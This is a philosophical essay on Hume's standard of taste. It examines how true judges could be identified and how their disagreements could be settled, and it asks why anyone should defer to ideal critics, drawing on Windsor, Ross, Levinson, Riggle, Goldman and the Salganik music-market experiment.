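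*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) rejects the assumption, shared by most of these accounts, that the judges' verdicts must converge. It argues that the joint verdict is the standard because that verdict includes blameless differences. If half of the true judges loved Ovid best and half loved Horace, their joint verdict could include both preferences and still exclude a preference for Ogilby. The article also reads the rules in light of Newton's method of analysis and synthesis, in which one reasons from observed effects to general principles and then applies the principles to further cases. Windsor's second and third steps work in roughly the same way.

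Windsor has the best explanation of why Hume wanted judges as well as rules, which is that judges can weigh a whole work. This exposes a gap in Hume's solution, because he identifies judges by their ability to notice a work's parts. The visitor who spotted the hand may be very bad at deciding how much it matters.

An examiner could also use old works to test this ability. She could collect twenty pairs of poems from the same country and decade, matching a poem that is still admired with one that was soon forgotten. She would then remove the poets' names and ask critics who don't know that country's literature which poem in each pair is better. A critic who guessed would choose the admired poem in fifteen or more pairs only about 2% of the time. A high score would show that the critic can recognise the sort of poem that lasts, which is useful only if lasting is a sign of merit.

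### Who kept the works alive?

Windsor's solution fails if the first step depends on critics, and Hume gives a reason to think it does. Late in the essay, he says that people of delicate taste are easy to recognise by their superior understanding, and that their approval of a work of genius spreads as each person they convince goes on to convince others.

Shelley takes this to mean that a work gains universal approval only after true judges have approved it. This would guarantee that the rules never conflict with the verdicts, but only because both came from the same people. It also creates a problem for Shelley's own reading, on which true judges are ideals. If no real person has ever been a true judge, no work could have become universally admired. He suggests that the first admirer may not have needed to be a true judge, as long as he happened to judge the work truly and could persuade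 others.

Noxon accepts the circle as a historical account. In a passage Windsor quotes, Noxon finds it hard to see how a work could survive without the admiration of the people who care most about art, or how a connoisseur could earn a reputation except by appreciating such works. Windsor replies that the circle would be fine if Hume were writing a history of taste, but that it can't justify ranking some tastes above others, which is what Hume is trying to do.

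Windsor thinks it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, as long as other people come to share it. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and his rediscovery in the early twentieth is usually credited to the art critic Roberto Longhi. Windsor says "so be it" if the majority needed a critic to point out what Caravaggio had achieved.

This is right if people attend to what the critic points out and then respond for themselves. You can still find the food terrible at a restaurant a friend recommended. But a recommendation can also change the response, much as red dye led the Bordeaux students to report raspberries in a white wine. Windsor thinks that critics can have no privileged role because a masterpiece needs everyone's consent, but that doesn't follow. If everyone consents because the critics told them to, the critics still have a privileged role.

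Hume also exaggerates how many people consented. To show that taste is more stable than philosophy, he says that Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes may give way to one another, but Terence and Virgil hold a "universal, undisputed empire" over people's minds. A few paragraphs later, he says that the French and English don't enjoy Terence's *Andria* because the woman at the center of the plot never appears on stage. He adds that a man of learning can make allowance for this, but a common audience can't. So the agreement about Terence was apparently only among learned readers, and Hume had left out the people who might have disagreed. Terence's standing hasn't lasted very well either, since Plato surely has many more readers today.

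The test's result can depend heavily on when someone applies it, since anyone applying it in 1850 would have left Caravaggio out. Windsor suggests that Caravaggio may not be a counterexample if his reputation doesn't waver again in the next two centuries, and that Kinkade's popularity won't count against the test if people have forgotten Kinkade by then. Perhaps so, but if anyone can answer a bad result by asking for two more centuries, no result can ever count against the test. Hume doesn't say how many nations and ages are enough, or how much disapproval a work can receive and still pass, so anyone using the test should set these thresholds in advance.

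Some works are lost before later generations can judge them. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, but only seven survive complete. Readers can't have rejected the others, because nobody has been able to read them for centuries. Long admiration may therefore be good evidence of a work's merit, even though a lack of it is poor evidence against a work.

### The same songs in eight worlds

People might also admire a work because others already do. Historians can't easily tell how much Homer's fame owes to an early lead, since they can't rerun history without it. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something similar to rerunning history, using pop songs. They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and ran two experiments with 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for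 teenagers.

Participants chose songs to listen to, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, and assignment was random, so neither the song nor the kind of people in a world could explain why a song did well in one world and badly in another.

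In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, the participants who saw download counts got a single list with the most popular song at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds, where participants could see the counts, than in the independent condition, where they could not. The inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first.

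Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and his colleagues measured how much each song's share of downloads differed between every pair of worlds, then averaged the differences over all 48 songs. For comparison, they randomly split the independent participants into two groups a thousand times and measured the differences between those groups. In both experiments, the worlds differed more than the groups did, and they differed even more in the second, where the songs were ranked by popularity. The second experiment doesn't show how much of this came from respect for other people's choices, since some participants may just have started at the top of the list.

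The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. "Best" here means most downloaded in the independent condition, where participants couldn't see anyone else's choices. This measures what those participants liked, not merit, but it is close to what Hume wanted to know, because he thought of merit as a tendency to please people once prejudice and fashion are removed.

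So the experiment gives Hume some support. Luck did not lift just any song to the top, and a truly dull poem is unlikely to have kept Homer's place for long. But a ranking among good works could owe a great deal to luck. If there had been only one world, people would have found it obvious why the winning song won. A critic who drew rules of art from that song might have drawn quite different rules from the winner in another world.

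Salganik and colleagues think that social influence is far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews, and that the small number of songs in their experiment also weakened its effect. But their participants could take part only once, so the experiment lacked the sort of correction Hume relies on, in which people decide whether the winning song is still worth hearing twenty years later.

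### When survival is evidence of merit

Hume's defence is that different audiences make different mistakes. A bad poet's friends can't flatter him for ever, and envy of a good poet has little effect abroad or after his death. Prejudices may prevail for a time, Hume says, but "they never unite in celebrating any rival to the true genius".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old poems are excellent. Any one city has an 80% chance of admiring an excellent poem, and a 10% chance of admiring an ordinary one because of luck or fashion.

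| Cities that all admire the poem | Excellent poems | Ordinary poems | Share that are excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Athens and Rome | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Athens, Rome and Paris | 25.6 | 0.95 | 96% |

Most of the poems admired in one city are ordinary, but hardly any of those admired in all three are. This assumes that readers in each city judge the poems independently. If readers in Rome and Paris admire whatever Athenians admired, the share of admired poems that are not ordinary stays at 30%, however many cities are added. Readers in Hume's four cities did not judge independently. Roman schoolboys learned to admire Homer from the Greeks, and the schools of Paris and London learned to admire him from both the Greeks and the Romans.

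A sceptic may refuse to grant that any of the poems are excellent. Hume can answer that by "excellent" he means only that they tend to please people whose taste is in good order. If separate audiences keep enjoying a poem, that is evidence of such a tendency, provided their enjoyment comes from the poem itself. Windsor points out that in the *Treatise* Hume says things can please us because of our nature, custom or caprice, and thinks that Hume's standard excludes caprice effectively but overlooks how far custom shapes taste. A bad poet loses his friends' support when they die, but a school syllabus can stay in use for centuries after the people who wrote it have died. Custom can also create real enjoyment through mere exposure, and a work that has been famous for centuries has had a lot of exposure.

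Windsor accepts that the test's reliability can be challenged, and refers readers to Anthony Savile's book *The Test of Time* (1982). Windsor's account doesn't depend on every famous work being good. Like the thermometer maker, he needs only a few reliable points, so he can be strict about which works to use.

Admiration is most reliable as evidence of a work's quality when it comes from people who did not learn it from earlier admirers. When Japanese woodblock prints became popular with French painters in the nineteenth century, no French school had taught the painters to revere them. Their enthusiasm was partly a fashion, but the fashion passed long ago and people still admire the prints. In this respect, the prints are a better reference than Virgil, whom European schools taught for centuries. A good reference must also be a work that people kept because they enjoyed it. If they needed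 it for worship or for teaching Latin grammar, its survival is weaker evidence of its beauty. They must also have had other works to choose from, because an epic that was the only book in the house would have had devoted readers whatever its quality.

Perhaps few works meet all of these conditions, and it can be hard to trace who taught whom to admire them. But an examiner could also copy the independent condition of the music experiment by giving unnamed passages from Homer and a forgotten epic, in equally good translations, to readers who have never heard of either. Most of these readers will lack practice, so she should choose passages that differ strongly in the quality she wants to make into a rule. If they prefer Homer, his reputation can't be the reason. If they show no preference, or prefer the forgotten epic, she should hesitate to draw rules from Homer, because such rules may only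 describe what schools have taught people to like.

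## Finding actual judges and handling their disagreements

Even with good tests and a good reference, an examiner still needs candidates to test. Hume writes that the joint verdict of true judges, "wherever they are to be found", is the standard of taste, which leaves open whether anyone has ever found one.

### Real critics or perfect ones

Hume sometimes seems to describe critics more perfect than any real person. He says that practice lets a critic pronounce on every performance "without danger of mistake", and that nothing escapes a delicate taste. This language fits the views of Shelley and Costelloe, who treat true judges as ideals, although Shelley's ideal judges can still differ in temperament. Their reading is attractive because a standard ought to be right. If true judges were only very good critics, they might all admire a bad poem, which would then count as good by the standard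 of taste.

Ross (2008), in *Humean Critics*, argues that true judges are real people, because practice and comparison come only with experience, and a critic who has them must have spent years reading, looking or listening. Windsor finds her argument compelling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Guyer, Galgut and Durà-Vilà among those who also dispute the reading of true judges as ideals. Hume's wording gives them some support. He says that a true judge "is observed" to be a rare character even in the most polished ages, which suggests that such people have existed.

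Ross's argument shows that a true judge must have a history of practice, but it doesn't show that anyone has practiced long enough to be one. For example, we could define the ideal judge as someone who has read every poem twice with perfect attention. That definition requires a lot of practice, but nobody meets it.

Real judges would have to specialise because of the experience they need, as Ross told the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2020). If a critic needs more than eight years of evenings to read 300 novels twice, doing as much for four arts would take more than 32 years. A joint verdict on an opera would therefore have to come from the few people who know opera.

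The circularity charge poses a different problem on each reading. If true judges are ideals, Hume can define good art by their approval without a circle, provided that the marks of a true judge don't depend on good art. But nobody can consult an ideal judge, so people have to guess what he would like, and they will probably guess that he likes what they do. Kieran (2008) argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* that people are unlikely to know reliably how even an ideal version of themselves would respond, because a person's character and life story affect what they appreciate. A student who loves Ovid may try to imagine her taste after forty more years of reading, but her taste will depend partly on what happens to her in those years.

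If true judges are actual people, others can test them. But actual people are fallible, so their approval can only be evidence that a poem has qualities fitted to please, not what makes it good. This keeps the definition of good art from being circular, but the search for judges is still circular if people choose them by checking whether they like good poems.

One can also combine the two readings. The five marks could describe an ideal that some real critics come closer to than others, just as people can tell which of two lines is straighter though nobody has drawn a perfectly straight one. That would be enough for Hume's claim that tastes are unequal. It is less helpful for choosing between particular critics, because one may be more delicate and the other better read. If the marks were independent and critics never tied, the chance that one of two critics would beat the other on all five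 would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. In the remaining cases, someone would have to weigh the marks against each other, and Hume doesn't say how.

### A reader and two reviewers

Suppose Hugo, who knows little about poetry, is thinking of buying a new collection. One reviewer, Ida, praises it, but another, Leo, says the rhythm is slack. Hugo can't make them take the examiner's tests, so he has to decide whom to trust from what he can see.

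Hume thinks Hugo should treat this like any other disputed question of fact. People "must produce the best arguments, that their invention suggests to them", and be patient with those who disagree. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell Hugo what to look for. Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) is more specific. Goldman, a philosopher of knowledge, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

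- what each expert argues, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree with one of them
- how people who assess experts rate them, for instance in awarding qualifications
- whether either expert has an interest or a bias
- how often each has been right before

Bias is the easiest thing for Hugo to check. If Leo is the poet's former husband, Hugo can discount what he says without knowing anything about verse. Prizes and academic posts are harder to use, because Hugo would have to know whether the people who awarded them were good judges, and Kivy's regress would start again. The number of reviewers on each side matters only if they made up their own minds. Six reviewers who repeat Ida's praise are no better evidence than Ida alone, just as, in Goldman's example, a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would believe him whatever he said.

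Hugo can read the poems himself, so arguments are more useful to him than they would be to a patient choosing between two surgeons. Leo can use Hume's method for silencing a bad critic. He reminds Hugo of a song whose dragging rhythm Hugo already dislikes, then shows him the same flaw in the poem. If Hugo then feels it too, he has some evidence that Leo notices things he misses. But Ida may also have noticed the dragging rhythm and thought the rest of the poem made up for it, so Hugo still doesn't know whether Leo's ear is better than hers.

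Reviewers also offer facts. In an interview with the Blog of the APA, Ross gives the example of Anselm Kiefer's *Burning Rods*, which has fourteen vertical strokes that, according to the museum's sign, refer to the fourteen pieces of the murdered Egyptian god Osiris. Ross thinks few viewers, if any, would work this out without help. A visitor can count the strokes and look up the myth, and so confirm that whoever wrote the sign knows something he didn't. But this doesn't show that the painting is good, because a dull painting could also have fourteen strokes.

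The last item on Goldman's list is the track record. He points out that a novice who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether the astronomer's prediction was right. No such event shows whether a critic was right about a poem, but Hugo could keep his own record of which critic he agrees with. He finds twelve older collections that Ida and Leo disagreed about and reads them before looking at the reviews. He sides with Leo on eight and with Ida on four. When he rereads all twelve a year later, he sides with Ida on nine.

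Hugo has come round to Ida's opinion on at least five books. If the pattern continues, Leo is good at predicting Hugo's first impression, while Ida is good at predicting what he will think once he knows a book well. Since Hume says florid works please at first and then pall, he would presumably tell Hugo to follow Ida. Twelve books are not many, though, and someone choosing by coin toss would side with Ida on nine or more about 7% of the time. Rereading may also have made Hugo fonder of all the books, which would favour whichever reviewer was more generous. He should therefore look separately at the books Ida liked less than Leo did, because growing fondness couldn't explain his cooling towards those.

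Ross told the Blog of the APA that she supports a simpler policy from another philosopher, Alan Goldman. Under this policy, people should find critics whose taste they share and follow their advice. Hugo would have chosen Leo this way after his first reading. He would probably have enjoyed Leo's recommendations, at least at first, but that wouldn't show that Leo was the better judge.

C. Thi Nguyen's "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers" (2020) describes how the search for experts can go wrong. In many fields, outsiders can recognise an expert by results. A farmer who can't smell truffles can learn which pig to trust by digging where it stops. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no such test and the field isn't linked to another field that has one. On an island, people can find experts only by using their own ability in the field. He thinks people with some ability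 can still make some progress, but he warns that people with poor judgment may choose bad experts, who then make that judgment worse. If Hugo has sentimental taste, he will choose sentimental reviewers, and the books they recommend will make him more sentimental and more certain that he chose well. The newspaper in the two-camp example had a similar problem because it let each panel's verdicts determine the next panel.

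Outsiders can only partly check a poetry reviewer's judgment. They can find out whether she changes her verdict when someone changes the poet's name, or whether she has read the poems she compares, but they can't check in the same way whether Ida was right to forgive the slack rhythm. Hugo can protect himself a little by choosing some of his books at random, since he will never find out what his favourite reviewer has missed if he buys only what she recommends.

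### Differences nobody is to blame for

Hugo's change of mind might have nothing to do with Ida's discernment. He was a year older, and Hume doesn't blame readers for moving, as they age, from Ovid's tender images to Horace's reflections on how to live. Hume writes that "we choose our favourite author as we do our friend", meaning that we like writers who resemble us.

Hume recognises two sources of blameless disagreement: a person's temperament and the manners of their age and country. He thinks the second explains why comedy doesn't transfer easily from one age or country to another. Ross mentions a similar division in the work of Anna Ribeiro, who traces people's default preferences to their constitution and their circumstances. Ross also compares works of art to friends, but she told the Blog of the APA that people sometimes outgrow their friends and sometimes have infatuations they later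 regret. Outgrowing a favourite author such as Ovid may be blameless, but someone who regrets an infatuation usually thinks they made a mistake.

Hume thinks these differences affect how much people approve or blame a work but do not erase the boundary between beauty and deformity. He calls it a plain error for a critic to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn all the rest. A lover of Ovid may therefore enjoy Horace less than others do, but he shouldn't call Horace a bad poet.

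This makes it hard to reach a joint verdict by voting. Suppose three true judges are 20, 40 and 50 years old. Hume supplies the favourite author at each age, and the rest of each ranking is invented.

| Age of judge | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 20 | Ovid, Horace, Tacitus, Ogilby |
| 40 | Horace, Tacitus, Ovid, Ogilby |
| 50 | Tacitus, Ovid, Horace, Ogilby |

Two of the three judges prefer Ovid to Horace, two prefer Horace to Tacitus, and two prefer Tacitus to Ovid, so whichever author wins, most of the judges would prefer another. Adding two judges with the fifty-year-old's ranking would put Tacitus clearly first, but that result would reflect the judges' ages more than the quality of Tacitus's writing.

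All three judges, however, put Ogilby last. If the joint verdict includes only the comparisons on which every judge agrees, it settles three of the six possible comparisons and leaves the other three to temperament. This is roughly what Hume wants. But a single eccentric judge who preferred Ogilby to Tacitus could remove that comparison from the verdict, so a rule of unanimity makes it even more important to choose the judges well.

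The eccentric judge might claim that his preference is blameless too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume's search for a standard leads him to the problem of deciding which disagreements are blameless. An examiner could test some of these claims by accepting them for the sake of argument. If Ogilby's admirer says his temperament suits plain verse, she can give him other plain verse, some of it in badly damaged copies. If he can't tell the originals from the damaged copies, his temperament doesn't explain his opinion of Ogilby. If he can, he may have the taste he claims, but he still has to show that Ogilby wrote plain verse well.

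The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that critics can differ because they are judging different species of beauty. Addison may be a better writer than John Locke if both are writing philosophy, but Milton was a poet, and it makes no sense to ask whether he was better than Addison. Some apparent disagreements about taste might disappear if people stopped making such comparisons.

### Groups of like-minded critics

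Ross expects qualified critics to form clusters that respond similarly. PopMatters' *What Has a Real Critic Got to Offer?*, a review of her book *Two Thumbs Up*, quotes her: "the density of the clusters indicates the comparative value of works". A work on which many qualified critics converge would rank above one that attracts only a few. Ordinary readers can then look for critics who suit them. If Hugo can't bear slack rhythms, he can follow Leo's cluster even if Ida's is equally qualified.

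This keeps a standard, provided that we count only critics who have the marks of a true judge. Ogilby's admirers can't qualify just by agreeing. But density is a poor way to choose between two clusters that both qualify. In the two-camp example, each camp has three critics. If newspapers hired three more people who think like critics 1, 2 and 3, the first cluster would become twice as dense, but works A, B and C would be no better.

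The reviewer for PopMatters similarly objects that clusters compete on unequal terms. She contrasts *Rolling Stone* with the six-page music magazine her niece makes at home. A publicist with only three advance copies of an album will probably not send one to the niece. A dense cluster may therefore form around an album because critics admire it, or because the publicist sent it to critics whom others copy. To use density as evidence, a reader would need to know how many of the critics heard the album and judged it independently.

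Ross also proposes a Suitability Requirement, under which critics should assess only types of work that can interest them. The PopMatters reviewer replies that nearly all critics do this already and still disagree. That seems true, but the requirement can still remove some pointless disagreements, such as those caused by a critic who dislikes all opera. The greater danger is that it also excludes useful criticism, since someone who takes no interest in a type of art may have noticed a fault that its enthusiasts have learned to ignore.

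### Separate worlds

Windsor's aesthetic worlds separate critics further than Ross's clusters do, because different worlds can require critics to have different marks, whereas Ross gives all critics one list. Windsor proposes that a work is good if its qualities are fitted, by nature and by culture, to please people who appreciate works of its world. Appreciating those works includes sharing their author's manners and opinions. An oversized hand can therefore be a fault in a Caravaggio without being one in a cubist portrait.

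Two worlds are not rival camps as long as each judges only its own works. A group of critics can therefore protect its taste by declaring itself a separate world, but it then gives up the right to condemn other people's taste. If critics 4, 5 and 6 do this, they can call D, E and F good of their kind, but they have no grounds for calling A, B and C bad, because those works are judged by a standard they don't share. Ogilby's admirers face the same difficulty. If they form a world of plain verse translation, *Paradise Lost* is not part of it, and they can't claim that Ogilby is better than Milton. To claim that, they have to put both poets in one world, where Milton's admirers can argue with them.

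This partly answers the worry that worlds would let any taste escape correction. But a critic could still declare a new world whenever he was losing an argument. To prevent this, an examiner could require a group to describe the kind of work it judges before she asks which works its members like. She could also require them to tell better from worse within that kind, consistently and without seeing the artists' names. Admirers of baroque painting could probably do both. A group that described its world as "whatever we enjoy" would fail the first requirement, since that isn't a kind of work.

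Outsiders must also be able to learn a world's standards, or only its members could tell whether its critics were good. Ross, quoted in PopMatters, asks whether a relatively affluent white heterosexual man can presume to judge works by black, gay, female or poor artists. On Hume's view he sometimes can, because a critic can learn an audience's circumstances and allow for manners unlike his own. Windsor complicates this by suggesting that the best judge shares the author's manners and opinions. If people can acquire these only by living a certain life, a world may have excellent critics whom nobody outside it can identify.

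When outsiders can learn to appreciate the works that each camp admires, they could help decide between camps that claim to judge the same kind of work. An examiner could recruit twenty people who know neither camp and spend equal time teaching them about each camp's favourites. She would vary which camp's works came first, conceal both camps' reputations, and then ask which works each person preferred. If fifteen or more preferred one camp's works, which would rarely happen by chance, that camp would have some support from outside its own membership. If the group split evenly and those on each side could still see merit in the other's favourites, the difference between the camps would look much more like the difference between readers who prefer Ovid and readers who prefer Horace.

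## Why defer to the preferences of ideal critics

Suppose the examiner succeeds, and everyone accepts her list of true judges. The judges love Beethoven's late string quartets, but Nora, who has listened happily to simple songs for years, finds the quartets dull. She asks why she should care what the judges enjoy.

For Jerrold Levinson, the real problem with Hume's essay is why someone who isn't an ideal critic should exchange the works she enjoys for works that a different sort of person enjoys ("Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem," 2002). Hume says that everyone agrees a true judge's character is worth having. But someone may agree and still not try to acquire it, just as many people think it would be good to know Latin but never study it.

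### Levinson's answer

Levinson starts from works that have lasted. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some works have pleased people in many ages and cultures, probably because they can give unusually rewarding experiences. These are the masterworks.
2. Some critics can appreciate masterworks fully and for the right reasons.
3. Critics who can do this are good at telling how rewarding other works can be. If they prefer one work to another, it can probably give a better experience.
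4. Other people have much the same capacities as these critics and could develop them.
5. So the works that these critics prefer would probably reward other people more too, once they had learned to appreciate them.
6. People have a reason to seek more rewarding experiences from art, and therefore a reason to follow the critics' preferences.

Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, notes that Levinson prefers to say that critics track the value of works rather than create it. On this view, Nora should follow the critics because they predict well what would reward her.

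Even if lasting fame is reliable evidence, the prediction could fail at the fourth step. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010) points out that Levinson needs people's capacities for enjoyment to cluster around a single peak. Its counterexample is an imagined poll on the young Britney Spears with two peaks, one at "terrible" and one at "quite good". If trained listeners divide this way over late Beethoven, Nora can learn little about herself from an average.

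The critics' experience may also mislead Nora. Suppose 100 people study the quartets for two years and 30 of them come to love them. The critics who recommend the quartets will all come from those 30, and each can truthfully say that the effort was worthwhile. But Nora's chance of coming to love the quartets may still be only 30%.

### Is it worth two years?

Suppose Nora would be one of the 30, but would need two years of practice. She would then enjoy the quartets more than she has ever enjoyed a song. It doesn't follow that the practice would be worth it, or that she has any reason to start now.

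Imagine that we could score her enjoyment of each hour out of ten. Songs give her 5, practice would give her 3, and the quartets would eventually give her 8. If she practices for an hour every evening for two years, she loses 1,460 points over those 730 hours compared with listening to songs. She then gains three points for every hour she spends on quartets instead of songs, so she needs about 487 hours to make up the loss. The late quartets last about three and a half hours in all, so she would have to hear the whole set about 140 times.

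Practice would also help Nora enjoy other music, so it could still be worthwhile. If she listened to 100 hours of such music a year, she would break even in just under five years. But suppose she still spends 400 hours a year on songs, and her training makes them seem a little thin, so they now give her 4 points an hour. She gains 300 points a year from the difficult music and loses 400 on the songs. Levinson would be right that the quartets are more rewarding, but she would still have been better off without them.

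*A Psychological Interpretation* questions whether rewards that take this much work should count. It describes it as odd to call someone capable of appreciating difficult avant-garde art if they would first need a couple of years of education. It also notes that after long training, the value of the art is hard to separate from the value of the preparation. Nora might enjoy reading scores and arguing with other listeners, but two years of chess could have given her similar pleasures.

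Even if the benefits of practice would outweigh the effort, Nora may not have a reason to begin. A young woman with no interest in pensions still has a reason to save, because she will want money when she is old whatever she does now. But Nora will want the quartets only if she practises, so she won't miss them if she doesn't. Her reason would have to come from something she already cares about, such as hearing the best music she can. Someone who puts on a song to relax after work may have no such ambition.

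The reason also can't simply be that Nora would enjoy herself more. If it were, a harmless pill that made her songs sound wonderful would be better than two years of practice. Levinson can reject the pill because his ideal critics enjoy works for the right reasons. But then Nora has to care about enjoying what deserves to be enjoyed, and she was asking why she should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* separates the question of what makes aesthetic value aesthetic from what makes it a value. Levinson's answer to the second question works best for people who already want more from art.

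### Mill and Railton

John Stuart Mill gives another reason to listen to experienced people. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that we can find out which of two is better by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, that one is more desirable. Mill calls these people competent judges and thinks their verdict is final. Nora should therefore ask people who know both the songs and the quartets.

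This is fairer to Nora than asking people who know only the quartets. But it isn't enough for the judges to have heard some songs, because a professor who loved songs at fifteen may no longer be able to enjoy them. Mill allows for such losses, but he uses them only in favour of the higher pleasures. He says that people who sink from higher pleasures into lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher. Nora can likewise say that the professor has lost the capacity to enjoy her songs.

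Nora could instead consult people who still enjoy both songs and quartets. Many of them choose a song on some evenings and a quartet on others. They might think the quartets greater and still refuse to give up songs for them. Their preferences would be good evidence that Nora is missing something, but no reason for her to exchange one kind of music for the other.

Peter Railton's "Aesthetic Value, Moral Value, and the Ambitions of Naturalism" (1998) gives critics a more modest role. For Railton, aesthetic value depends on a match between objects and widely shared capacities for enjoyment. Good critics have no authority of their own, but we listen to them because they can usually detect this match, much as a smoke alarm detects smoke.

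If the critics loved the quartets only because their teachers had played them so often, Railton could dismiss their preference as bad evidence. Mill would find this harder, because his judges need only have experienced both pleasures. But the quartets may be a good match for people in general without being one for Nora. If she has trouble hearing differences in pitch, they could have all the value Railton describes and still give her nothing. So Railton can explain why the quartets are good without giving every listener a reason to study them.

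### Wieand and Carroll

Jeffrey Wieand doubts that people can change their taste very much. According to *A Psychological Interpretation*, he held in *Hume's Real Problem* (2003) that true judges are useful mainly because they tell us what sort of people we are. We have good taste if we largely agree with them and bad taste if we don't. Wieand also thinks the five marks are enough to identify the judges, so he doesn't need Levinson's masterworks.

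Levinson rejected this in "The Real Problem Sustained" (2003). *A Psychological Interpretation* takes his side, and compares true judges with women who have four kinds of colour receptor instead of the usual three. These women can distinguish colours that look identical to everyone else, but other people feel no need to measure themselves against them. Their sensitivity may even be a nuisance, like the supertaster's sensitivity to bitterness, since an evenly painted wall may look patchy to them. People do care about their IQ, although they can do little to raise it, because they think intelligence helps with other things they want.

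Nora would need a similar reason to mind having bad taste, and Wieand doesn't supply one. But his view is closer than Levinson's to what Hume set out to prove, since tastes could be unequal even if nobody had a reason to improve theirs.

Carroll's objection applies if people can improve. If Nora can learn to look for what the critics look for, she can use their method herself and no longer needs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about rules of art. A critic can find such rules only by first judging some works without them, so it is unclear why she should then judge by rules. She can't expect better results, because a rule based on her observations is no more secure than the observations.

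This is a good objection to deferring forever. After her two years, Nora should trust her own ear about the quartets she has studied. But she can't use the method before she has learned it, and even a perfect critic can't have heard everything, so critics remain useful for works she hasn't yet studied.

### Kieran on our ideal selves

Nora might try to avoid relying on other people by asking what she would enjoy if she became an ideal critic. Kieran objects that people are unlikely to know this reliably, and his objection depends on two ways practice can change her taste. It can refine her taste, so that she hears more of what she already listens for, or reconfigure it, so that she listens for something else. She may be able to guess the effects of refinement, because she has probably noticed more in a favourite song on the tenth hearing. But if she now wants music to comfort her, she can't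 easily guess what she would like once she wanted it to surprise her.

A defender of ideal critics could give Nora's ideal self superhuman powers, such as perfect memory and the ability to imagine living any life. Kieran thinks this answers part of the worry but undermines much of the reason for appealing to ideal critics, which was presumably that an ideal critic is someone like us without our defects. If a being has imagined living a thousand lives, it is no longer clear that Nora would find rewarding what it finds rewarding. Kieran concludes that if theories basing artistic value on people's responses need idealised critics, we should reject those theories.

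His argument weakens Levinson's advice less if the critics are real people, because Nora can ask them what they enjoy instead of imagining it. She still has to guess whether her taste would develop as theirs did, so a critic who started out loving the same songs would be the best to ask.

### Would perfect critics all be alike?

In *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*, Levinson (2010) sees a "curious tension" between the fact that some artworks are better than others and the fact that personal taste matters. He calls all of a person's aesthetic preferences together her "aesthetic personality", and thinks it is part of what makes her who she is. He worries that if all ideal critics prefer the best works, they all have the same preferences. As Nora improved, she would become harder to tell apart from everyone else who had improved. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas says that if everyone loved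 the same things, it would be "a desolate, desperate world".

Levinson offers three ways for perfected critics to remain different, the first being that they would have reached perfection by different paths. Nora, for example, would always be the person who used to love those songs. Riggle replies that a history makes someone an individual but isn't a preference. By Levinson's own definition, a history can cause an aesthetic personality without being part of one.

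Levinson relies most on his second answer, that critics can have different favourites among works of equal value. Riggle asks whether such favourites are part of an aesthetic personality. One critic may want to look at a Warhol today while another prefers a Motherwell, but that could be a passing mood. Levinson still needs to identify a kind of preference that helps make people who they are but has no bearing on which works are better.

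Levinson's last answer is that critics with different memories would have different experiences of the same quartet. Riggle again points out that experiences aren't preferences. People prefer works because of the experiences they have, so if Levinson widened his definition to include experiences, he would have to explain how the critics could enjoy works in very different ways and still agree about works of every kind. And if the critics' choices never revealed the difference, nobody else would notice it, so it is unclear why this uniqueness would be worth protecting.

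Riggle's replies to the first and third answers are convincing, but the second can still be defended. A reader who loves Ovid best for forty years has a lasting preference, not a passing mood. If there were ten kinds of art, with three equally good masterworks in each, critics could choose their favourites in 3^10 = 59,049 ways without disagreeing about merit. Riggle himself mentions in a note that Levinson could use Hume's remarks on temperament. On the reading in *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste*, the joint verdict includes blameless differences, so true judges wouldn't share all their preferences.

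In *Reply to Riggle*, Levinson (2013) defended his position and introduced a broader idea, the "aesthetic profile". He also conceded that his proposals were unclear and weak in places, and that the problem might be less serious than it had seemed.

### Riggle's alternative

Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that uniqueness was ever the right concern. He says it wouldn't bother him if every city contained someone with nearly the same taste as his. He imagines two people with the same taste, one of whom decides to learn to appreciate Schubert's piano sonatas. The other could become unique by choosing Brahms instead, but that seems a poor reason to choose Brahms. And even if being unique were good for us in some other way, that wouldn't show that the critic's taste falls short as taste. Similarly, believing a comforting falsehood may make someone happier, but that doesn't make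 it a better belief.

He thinks people have more reason to fear losing what they love. His example is Oliver, who loves Proust and the band Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic called Oscar offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted but worries that his improved self would no longer care about Radiohead in the same way. It makes no difference to him how many other people love the band.

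Beauty can also make people less interested in looking for more of it. Riggle quotes the American painter Charles Burchfield, who wrote of the countryside around his home, "This is my beauty—all the beauty I wish for". When people told him about Italian skies, he didn't envy the Italians. A critic who wanted to appreciate everything would have to treat such devotion as a distraction.

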